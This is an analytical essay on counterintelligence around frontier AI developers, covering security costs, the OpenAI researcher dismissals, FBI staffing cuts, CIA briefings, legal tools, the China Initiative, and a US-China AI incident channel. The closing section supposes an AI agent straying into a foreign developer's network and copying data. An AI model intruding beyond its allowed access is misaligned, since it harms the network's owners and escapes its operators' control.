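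By a rough calculation, security measures that slowed a company's research by 10% would set it back about 1.2 months a year. If a theft would save a rival four months, the measures would have to cut the annual chance of such a theft by more than 30 percentage points to protect the company's lead on balance. The case for security is stronger if criminals could do serious harm with a stolen model, or if the measures slowed research by less than 10%.

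The Manhattan Project faced the same trade-off. General Leslie Groves wanted scientists to know only what their own jobs required. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, persuaded him to allow wider discussion there because the problems were so closely connected. The laboratory finished the atomic bomb in a little over two years, but Klaus Fuchs, a scientist there who had passed British security checks, gave the design to the Soviet Union.

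Vetting and monitoring can also turn into suspicion of people from particular countries. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, five of whom work for foreign intelligence services. If its software flags 80% of the spies and 1% of everyone else, it will flag four spies and about 50 innocent people. Investigators who then concentrate on the Chinese-born employees among those flagged will probably harass innocent people and may overlook an American with gambling debts.

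The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, showed how much harm such suspicion can do. Prosecutors dropped several cases against academics, and the department ended the programme after concluding that it had created a perception of bias. In a survey of about 1,300 American academics of Chinese descent, published in 2023 by Yu Xie and colleagues, 42% said they were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the country.

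AI companies have more to lose than most employers from excluding foreign researchers. A 2022 count by the think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. At their highest level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues limit the most sensitive methods to people whom a single country's government has cleared. An American developer that applied this rule widely would lose many of its best researchers, and some of them might go to work for Chinese competitors.

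Chinese developers restrict their staff too. The Information reported in March 2025 that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports so that they could not travel abroad freely. This may make it harder for the CIA to recruit them, but it also gives talented people a reason to work elsewhere.

### Secrecy and dissent at OpenAI

Rules against leaks can also stop employees from telling outsiders about safety problems. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

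The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

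Both accounts could be partly true. An evaluator such as METR needs some confidential information to do its work, but a company cannot let every employee decide alone which secrets to share. To judge the dismissals fairly, an outsider would need to know what the researchers disclosed, whether OpenAI's arrangements with METR covered it, and whether the company had punished other employees for similar breaches. The public accounts do not answer these questions. The FBI arrested the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI's conference room on the same day as the announcement, but no public information connects the two cases.

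OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for allegedly leaking information. He had warned the board that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies. Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a document about future safety measures, which he had checked for sensitive material and sent to three outside researchers for comments. OpenAI said his warnings had not led to his dismissal.

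Even if OpenAI was right in all of these cases, employees may become more cautious about raising concerns. That could weaken its counterintelligence as well as its safety work, because an employee who fears an investigation may also hide a suspicious approach or an accidental leak. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection as early as their second level. Employees who trust the company's reporting system have less reason to take confidential documents elsewhere.

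Since January 2026, California law has forbidden developers of frontier models from retaliating against safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to address the problem. The law does not list private evaluators such as METR among the recipients of protected reports.

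## Counterintelligence by governments

The NSA can sometimes intercept a foreign intelligence service's messages, but most of what that service wants from frontier AI is on private companies' computers. *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, Feith's testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, contrasts this with the Cold War, when government laboratories, military sites and a fairly small group of defence contractors held much of America's most sensitive technology.

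A government warning to an AI company can fail at any of several steps. If the NSA intercepts a message in which a Chinese contractor asks for an AI company's unpublished test results, an analyst must first work out which company the message is about. The agency then has to write a warning that hides how it learned of the request, because a careless one could prompt the contractor to change its phones. Someone at the company must also have permission to read the warning. The company can search its logs only if the warning includes something to search for, such as a name or a server address, but those details are often the ones that would expose the source.

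The US government normally gives security clearances only to American citizens, but leading developers employ many foreign researchers. A head of security may therefore know that a foreign intelligence service is interested in a project but not be allowed to tell the person who runs it.

A 2015 directive requires American intelligence agencies to warn people about plans to kill, seriously injure or kidnap them, but it does not cover theft. President Biden partly filled this gap for AI in October 2024 with a memorandum that made foreign operations against the AI industry a top intelligence priority and told agencies to give developers timely counterintelligence information.

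Feith wants a more permanent arrangement. He argues that a start-up can cross a "counterintelligence threshold" within months, when a prototype suddenly works, and that the US government has no systematic way of noticing. He proposes giving companies past the threshold a named contact, threat intelligence and voluntary security reviews, with stricter duties only for those that receive classified information or sensitive contracts. The government already knows about large developers such as OpenAI, so the idea matters most for small suppliers and for start-ups with one valuable method. Feith also wants the government to help leading developers vet their staff. This could catch people whom a company would never suspect, but an engineer could also lose a job because of secret information that neither the engineer nor the company can check.

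### The July 2026 hearing

On 21 July 2026 the House Intelligence Committee asked former officials how threats had changed since the attacks of September 2001. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that the officials wanted the intelligence agencies to put more resources into protecting AI companies. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said that China's Ministry of State Security would now be "looking at frontier model companies". H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, said that the fight against terrorism had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese spies in American firms. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said that AI could help detect foreign agents as well as hackers.

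Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, was the most critical of how the agencies are organised. In his written testimony, *25 Years After 9/11*, he called American intelligence efforts "far too siloed, under-resourced, and unprepared" for threats from other states. He suggested that Congress consider abolishing or replacing the office of the director of national intelligence, which it created after 2001 to coordinate the agencies. He also noted that Section 702, the law that lets agencies collect foreigners' communications with the help of American companies, had lapsed on 12 June. Existing court approvals might let some collection continue for a time. If collection stopped, the government would have fewer warnings to pass on.

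McMaster and Buchanan served presidents of different parties, so their agreement is not simply partisan. But both were former officials, and their argument depended more on how attractive AI companies are to spies than on known losses. The gap between policy on quantum computing and policy on AI is more concrete. Recent executive orders on quantum computing gave the FBI and the intelligence agencies specific work protecting that research. Defense One notes that the White House had told security agencies to help safeguard AI but had set up no equivalent counterintelligence framework.

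Rick Crawford, chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, wanted fewer barriers between intelligence collection and law enforcement, but only with strict oversight. In his opening statement, he said the United States "must not—and need not—replicate" the surveillance systems of authoritarian states (House Intelligence Committee, 2026). Avoiding such surveillance is harder when protecting AI companies than when protecting a weapons laboratory, because an agency that looks for spies at an ordinary company will collect information about thousands of people who never agreed to government monitoring.

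### The dispute over FBI staffing

Even accurate warnings are of little use without agents to follow them up. Lucas (2026), in *FBI's spy hunting squads hit with deep cuts*, reported for NPR in October that President Trump's focus on violent crime and immigration had left FBI counterintelligence short of people. According to Raw Story's account of the NPR report, *Patel's FBI makes 'terrifying' cuts as agency shifts to Trump midterm vows* (2026), five unnamed people said that counterintelligence squads in many of the FBI's 56 field offices had filled only 50% to 60% of their posts, and that several offices had cut the number of squads in half. Kash Patel, the FBI director, gave no specific order to do this. The heads of field offices moved people to the new priorities and did not replace them.

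Two people told NPR that the FBI had lost more than 1,500 agents since January 2025. New recruits had reduced the net loss to about 650, but they can't immediately replace agents experienced in catching spies. Many analysts had also moved from counterintelligence to work on violent crime, which made it harder to open counterintelligence cases and interpret evidence.

Other reports support the general picture. *A quarter of FBI agents are assigned to immigration enforcement*, a Washington Post story in the Daily Herald, cites FBI data obtained by Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, showing that about 3,000 of roughly 13,000 agents were working on immigration, with more than 40% doing so in the largest offices. A letter from Rep. Krishnamoorthi's office cited reports that specialists in particular foreign countries were taking turns on immigration cases. CNN's Rabinowitz reported that Patel had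 dismissed a dozen people from a counterintelligence unit that monitored Iran because they had worked on the investigation into classified documents at Trump's Florida home.

Patel describes the changes as an improvement. In a draft letter to staff in May, he said the FBI had cut bureaucracy and moved 1,000 agents into field offices (Sorace, 2026, *Patel says FBI has cut bureaucracy, moved 1,000 agents to field offices*). In July the FBI announced 113 arrests of foreign spies and a 53% rise in counterintelligence arrests (Legis1).

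Both sides' figures could be right. An arrest often comes at the end of an investigation that began a year or more earlier, so a weakened squad can go on making arrests for some time. Arrest totals also leave out much of the work. After 2002, according to The Bulwark, the FBI tried to block or trap foreign agents in advance instead of only hunting those who had already got in. If an engineer turns down someone posing as a consultant because an FBI agent warned her, that success does not appear in the arrest total.

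There is fairly strong evidence that the FBI moved many people away from counterintelligence, because the bureau's own data support part of what the unnamed sources said. But national figures do not show whether AI companies lost protection. Staffing at the San Francisco office matters far more to these companies than the national average, and the FBI's director, who calls AI one of his highest counterintelligence priorities, may have spared the agents who work on it.

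Coordination between agencies has also been in dispute. Defense One (2025) explained, when the National Counterintelligence and Security Center was facing cuts, that the centre keeps agencies running double agents from interfering with each other and combines their reports to spot campaigns such as Chinese recruitment of scientists. That September the House Intelligence Committee (2025) approved a bill to reorganise American counterintelligence. The FBI objected to proposals that would give the director of national intelligence more control over its cases. A single manager might notice that the same false recruiter had contacted two AI companies, but agents would need another office's approval before acting.

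### The Super Intelligence Force and the NSA

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. Nine days later, when the Justice Department announced an arrest over a recorder found at OpenAI, Clayton said the case showed why the force was "so important". But the case is poor evidence of what the force can do, because OpenAI's staff found the recorder before Trump announced the force, and Clayton thanked the FBI for the arrest.

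A force led by the director of national intelligence could help with the problem Jones described, because it could ask the NSA, the CIA and the FBI what each knows about threats to the same company. But Jones also complained that the director has little control over the agencies' budgets. The force will make little difference if it can only invite agencies to meetings, without the power to decide who must warn a company and how quickly.

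The NSA has worked with developers for longer. In September 2023 it set up an AI Security Center inside the part of the agency that already shared threat information with defence contractors. The centre has published advice with allied agencies on running AI systems safely and protecting training data. The NSA can also publish what it learns about an adversary, as it did in the September advisory on distillation. Published advice reaches small companies that have nobody with a clearance, but the adversary can read it too. To warn one developer about a specific threat, the agency needs a private channel, and outsiders cannot judge how well such a channel works.

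Some developers may not want a close relationship with the NSA. Because the agency also hacks, it has a reason to keep some software flaws secret and use them itself. Foreign customers may wonder what a company gives in return for the agency's help.

### The CIA's briefings for AI companies

On 8 December 2026 the Washington Post reported that the CIA was giving top-secret intelligence on China's AI programmes to leading American developers. TechSpot's *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026) summarises the report, which relied on one current and two former officials. One of them said the CIA had created a new unit for this work. Two of the officials named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's AI company as recipients, but the Post could not confirm which companies take part or how detailed the briefings are. The CIA declined to comment. The current official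 said Congress knew about the programme.

The briefings reportedly cover where Chinese developers are advancing, where they are stuck, and which American technologies Chinese spies want. Only the last is counterintelligence, a warning that helps a company keep what it already has. The first two are intelligence about competitors, which helps a company decide what to build. The following invented messages show how one can gradually become the other.

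| Message to an American developer | What it gives the company |
|---|---|
| The consultant who wrote to your engineer works for Chinese intelligence | A warning |
| Chinese spies are looking for your method of linking chips | A warning, and a hint that Chinese developers lack such a method |
| Chinese developers are having trouble training large models on Chinese chips | A general assessment of competitors |
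| Here is how a particular Chinese company trains its unreleased model | A competitor's trade secret |

The CIA long refused to steal foreign companies' secrets for American ones. Robert Gates, its director in 1992, quoted an officer who was prepared to give his life for his country "but not for a company". In 2014, President Obama banned intelligence collection meant to advantage American companies. President Biden's 2022 order on electronic surveillance again barred agencies from collecting trade secrets to "afford a competitive advantage to United States companies".

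The briefings do not necessarily break that order. The order covers electronic surveillance, so it may not apply to what a human source tells the CIA. It also restricts the purpose of collection, so an agency that collects a report on Chinese chips for the president and later shows it to Google could argue that helping Google was never the purpose. This argument gets weaker once a permanent unit exists to brief companies, because collectors will know who the readers are and what information they want.

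One argument for the briefings is that frontier AI is now closer to a weapons programme than to an ordinary product. During the Cold War the CIA stole Soviet weapons plans and gave them to American defence contractors, who used them to design better aircraft and missiles. But those contractors built for the Pentagon, which decided what it needed and paid for it. OpenAI and Google sell most of their work to the public, so their shareholders would get much of the benefit.

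Accurate intelligence might also calm the competition. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. By September 1961, after satellites had photographed Soviet territory, American analysts put the number at between 10 and 25. Developers who wrongly think that a Chinese rival is about to overtake them may cut short their safety tests. The CIA's briefings could correct that mistake. But they could also encourage companies to rush if the agency overestimated China or if Chinese developers really were close.

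The main argument against sharing intelligence about foreign AI research with developers is that the government would be favouring some companies over others. Five large companies would learn which approaches had failed in China, while a start-up would have to pay to find out for itself. A company that gets valuable briefings may also hesitate to criticise the officials who provide them. Sharing would put sources at greater risk too, because a developer that suddenly drops a line of research may reveal what it has learned, and foreign services are already trying to recruit its staff.

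The briefings also weaken America's complaints about Chinese theft. Washington has long argued that it is normal for governments to spy for national security but not to help companies. In 2000 James Woolsey, a former CIA director, admitted that the United States had spied on European companies that paid bribes. He said it had told the governments being bribed, not the American firms competing for the same contracts. If American companies now receive intelligence directly, other governments will find it harder to believe that Washington observes this distinction.

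Beijing made this point within a day. Stan (2026), in *China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs*, quotes Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning as saying that American agencies had "mischaracterized competition as a security issue, and stolen trade secrets from other countries". Her complaint about unfair competition is reasonable if the CIA is passing on trade secrets, but nothing published so far shows that it is. Mao also did not address the much better evidence that Chinese intelligence officers have stolen technology for Chinese industry.

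Warning companies that they are targets is easy to defend, and an American agency could also warn an allied country's developer. General assessments of Chinese progress are also defensible if the government offers them to every serious developer. Passing on a particular company's secrets would be conduct that the United States prosecutes when China does it.

### What the legal tools must prove

A government that catches a thief can respond in several ways, and each requires different proof. The table covers the main American ones.

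| Tool | What the government must show | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-secret charge | The owner took reasonable steps to protect valuable secret information, and the defendant took it for someone else's benefit, knowing this would harm the owner | A jury, beyond reasonable doubt |
| Economic espionage charge | The defendant stole a trade secret, intending or knowing that this would benefit a foreign government or someone acting for one | A jury, beyond reasonable doubt |
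| Foreign agent charge | The defendant worked in the United States under a foreign government's direction or control without notifying the attorney general | A jury, beyond reasonable doubt |
| Sanctions for trade-secret theft | A foreigner knowingly took part in, supported or benefited from a significant theft that threatens national security or the economy | Officials |
| Export blacklist | There is reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that an organisation acts against American security or foreign policy interests | A committee of officials |
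| Domain seizure | There is probable cause to believe that criminals used the domain or paid for it with the proceeds of crime | A judge, usually after hearing only the government |

The table omits the Espionage Act of 1917 because the Act protects information about national defence, which courts have generally taken to mean information that the government itself keeps secret. A thief who copies a private company's model therefore usually faces trade-secret charges. The defendant could then argue that the company had not taken reasonable steps to keep the weights secret, for example if it left them on unprotected laptops.

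Economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison, compared with ten for ordinary trade-secret theft. But the extra element can be hard to prove, as prosecutors found when a judge threw out Linwei Ding's espionage convictions. The foreign agent charge is the only one in the table that requires proof of direction or control, so a conviction on it is the best evidence of a state operation. The same requirement makes it the hardest charge to use against a thief who planned to offer the material to a government later.

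The United States can use sanctions and blacklists against people its police cannot arrest. Officials can rely on secret evidence, which raises the risk of mistakes. In January 2021 the Pentagon listed the phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company, which would have barred Americans from owning its shares. Xiaomi sued, and in March a judge blocked the decision because the government had too little evidence. The Pentagon removed the company from the list in May. Few targets get this result, because courts usually defer to the government on national security and many foreign companies never sue.

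Seizing a domain can stop an operation quickly, as it did with QTFY's two platforms, but it does not punish anyone, and the hackers can register another domain.

### The China Initiative

The Justice Department's China Initiative is the best recent evidence of what happens when a government looks for spies partly by looking for links to one country. The department started it in November 2018 in response to a real problem. It had just brought Yanjun Xu from Belgium to stand trial for economic espionage, and it wanted prosecutors across the country to find similar cases. Many of them instead charged academics who had not told American universities or funding agencies about work in China, an omission that can be a crime but is not spying.

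In December 2021 MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases and about 150 defendants under the US Justice Department's China Initiative, because the department had never released a full list. Only 19 of the cases included charges under the main law against economic espionage and trade-secret theft. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and courts had convicted about a quarter. Many defendants were in China, where American police could not arrest them, so the low conviction rate does not by itself prove that the cases were weak. The ethnic pattern is also partly to be expected in a programme about spying for China. The cases against academics in the United States are better evidence of weak cases, because those defendants could answer the charges and many of the prosecutions failed.

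Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, was one of these academics. The FBI suspected him of spying and watched him and his son for nearly two years but found no evidence. Prosecutors then charged him with hiding from NASA his ties to a Chinese university. At the trial, an FBI agent admitted that he had used false information to put Hu on a no-fly list. The jury could not agree, and a judge acquitted Hu in September 2021. He had already lost his job, though the university later offered it back.

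Matthew Olsen, who ended the programme in February 2022, said he had found no evidence that prejudice had motivated prosecutors. An unprejudiced prosecutor can produce the same result as a prejudiced one if told to find cases connected with China. Investigators who look hard at one group will find more paperwork offences in it, even if other groups commit just as many.

The United States also lost talent, although it is unclear how much the initiative contributed. Besides the academics who told Yu Xie and colleagues that they had thought about leaving, more than 1,400 scientists of Chinese descent moved from American to Chinese institutions in 2021, 22% more than the year before. Chinese universities were offering good salaries and laboratories, and the pandemic had kept many families apart, so some would have left anyway.

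Efforts to protect secrets can give a rival more expertise than most spies could steal, even if they drive away only one person. Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his security clearance in 1950 after the FBI accused him of having been a Communist. The US government kept him under partial house arrest for five years, then let him go to China, where he led the missile programme. There is no good evidence that he had spied for China.

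Americans still disagree about how to apply this lesson. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports on a June hearing of the House committee on China where some witnesses described decades of technology theft and others warned against broad measures aimed at China. Investigators can reduce this conflict by looking first at conduct, such as mass downloads, hidden payments or false names, and asking about foreign ties only afterwards. This approach would have led them to Xu's engineer, who had given an unapproved paid talk abroad, but it might miss a careful spy with no record of odd behaviour.

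### How China protects its developers

The Chinese government has good reasons to fear foreign spies. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 of the CIA's sources between 2010 and 2012, one of the agency's worst losses in decades. American investigators disagreed about whether a traitor had exposed the sources or China had broken the CIA's communications. China never announced the operation, so a list of its public spy cases would have omitted the country's greatest known counterintelligence success.

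China has dealt with the division between state intelligence agencies and the private companies that spies target by giving the state more power over companies. Its counter-espionage law previously focused on state secrets and intelligence, but a revision that took effect in July 2023 also protects other "documents, data, materials and items" related to national security and interests, without defining those interests. Cyberattacks on government bodies and critical infrastructure now count as espionage. Officers can inspect suspects' devices and stop people from leaving the country. The state can also designate organisations that must vet staff for sensitive posts and train them against spying. Designated companies can't refuse these duties, whereas an American company can refuse a government security review of the kind Feith proposes. It is not publicly known which AI developers China has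 designated, if any.

The vague definition makes the law flexible and easy to abuse. A foreigner who asks about a developer's chip supply may be a spy, an investor or a journalist, and none of them can tell in advance which facts concern national security. In March 2023, shortly before the revision, police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that checks companies' backgrounds, and detained five Chinese employees. In July 2025 a Beijing court sentenced an employee of the Japanese drug company Astellas to three and a half years for spying, on evidence that outsiders could not examine. Such a verdict is therefore weaker evidence of guilt than one reached in public by an American court, although the defendant may still have been guilty.

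China also limits travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025, citing unnamed people, that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that travellers might reveal secrets, or that the United States might detain them as Canada had detained Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, at American request in 2018. DeepSeek's parent company also reportedly held employees' passports. Together, these reports suggest that both the state and employers restrict travel, but not that every Chinese AI researcher faces a ban. The restrictions also separate researchers from foreign colleagues.

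The Ministry of State Security increasingly warns the public directly. It opened a WeChat account in August 2023, and it runs a hotline for reporting suspected spying, with rewards of 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) or more for the most valuable tips. In August 2025 it warned about poisoned training data. Such warnings can help small companies without security staff. But rewards for reporting suspicious people also encourage the kind of false suspicion that did so much harm in the United States.

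Minister Chen Yixin's article of September 2026 shows how broadly the ministry defines security. Martin reports that it appeared in the internet regulator's journal and listed six major risks from AI. The first was to China's "political security, institutional security, and ideological security", because "hostile forces" could use AI to spread rumours cheaply. Chen also discussed espionage and data leaks, American technology controls, and the use of AI in war. Western counterintelligence officials would share his concern about stolen data and automated hacking, but democracies do not normally treat the spread of unwelcome political opinions as a counterintelligence problem unless a foreign state is behind it.

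Chen also criticised foreign export controls and "closed-source ecosystems". His ministry has less to protect in an open-weight model, but Chinese developers still have other secrets. A day after his article, the regulator published a new AI governance framework that covers autonomous agents and names "loss of control" as a core risk. The framework is guidance, not law, but it shows that Chinese officials worry about accidents as well as enemies.

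### Britain

Britain relies less than China on compulsion and gives companies more direct advice than the United States traditionally has. Since March 2023 MI5 has run the National Protective Security Authority, which advises businesses and universities on foreign spying. Its guidance for start-ups covers decisions such as which investors to accept and what to show visitors. In October 2023 the heads of the domestic security services of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand appeared together in California to promote five principles for protecting new technology. Such advice is inexpensive and does not require the government to accuse anyone, but founders can ignore it.

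British law now also makes it easier to prosecute technology theft. Under the National Security Act 2023, someone who takes a trade secret for a foreign power can go to prison for up to 14 years. Prosecutors can succeed by showing that the defendant intended to benefit a foreign power, without proving which one. A thief who copied a model and offered it to several governments could therefore be guilty even if none of them had replied.

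In September 2025, prosecutors dropped charges against two men accused of spying for China. Both had denied the charges, which were brought under a 1911 law covering information useful to an "enemy". Prosecutors said the government had not given them enough evidence that China had been a threat to national security at the time of the alleged offences. The 2023 act no longer requires an enemy, but the case still shows that a government's wish to avoid offending another state can affect a prosecution even after the police have finished investigating.

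### The American and Chinese incident channel

In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. The channel's most obvious use is to explain an AI agent's accidental intrusion before the victim retaliates.

Whether the victim should believe the explanation depends heavily on when it arrives. Suppose Chinese officials find an American AI agent in a developer's network and think there is a 20% chance that it got there by accident. Suppose also that Washington would report 90% of real accidents before China found them, and would invent an accident in advance for only 5% of its spying operations, because doing so would draw attention to them. An early report would then raise the probability of an accident to

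0.20 × 0.90 / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 82%

If Washington explained itself only after China complained, spies would have much more reason to lie. If spies then falsely claimed an accident 60% of the time, and honest officials still explained 90% of real accidents, the same message would raise the probability of a real accident only to 27%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a communication channel also needs rules about prompt reporting.

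Past channels between governments have a mixed record. They can correct a misunderstanding, but they cannot help much when an accusation is true. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous, and their leaders used it during the 1967 Middle East war. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed on a link for cyber incidents. The Obama administration used it in October 2016 to warn Russia about interfering in the American election, but the warning did not settle the dispute.

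China has also declined to answer calls at tense moments. After an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in April 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach senior Chinese officials. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Beijing may see a quick call as letting Washington avoid the consequences of its own behaviour. Obama and Xi's 2015 agreement on commercial hacking included a promised hotline on cybercrime, but it did not prevent later disputes.

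The official who answers on an AI channel may also not know the truth. Intelligence services hide operations from their own diplomats, so a diplomat who denies one may be sincere. The developer has the logs, but its lawyers may not want to give them to a foreign government, and full logs could show a rival how the model works or where the victim's network is weak. The two governments could agree in advance on a small set of facts to exchange, such as the time of the intrusion, the addresses the agent used, what it copied and when the developer stopped it. The victim could compare most of these with its own records.

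The channel is therefore most likely to help with short intrusions in which the agent took little and the developer noticed quickly. It would help little with a long theft or suspected sabotage, because the victim would want proof that no message can provide. The channel would be more valuable if the two governments used it regularly for minor accidents, because each could learn how often the other's explanations matched the evidence. Neither government has published an example of a message sent through it.
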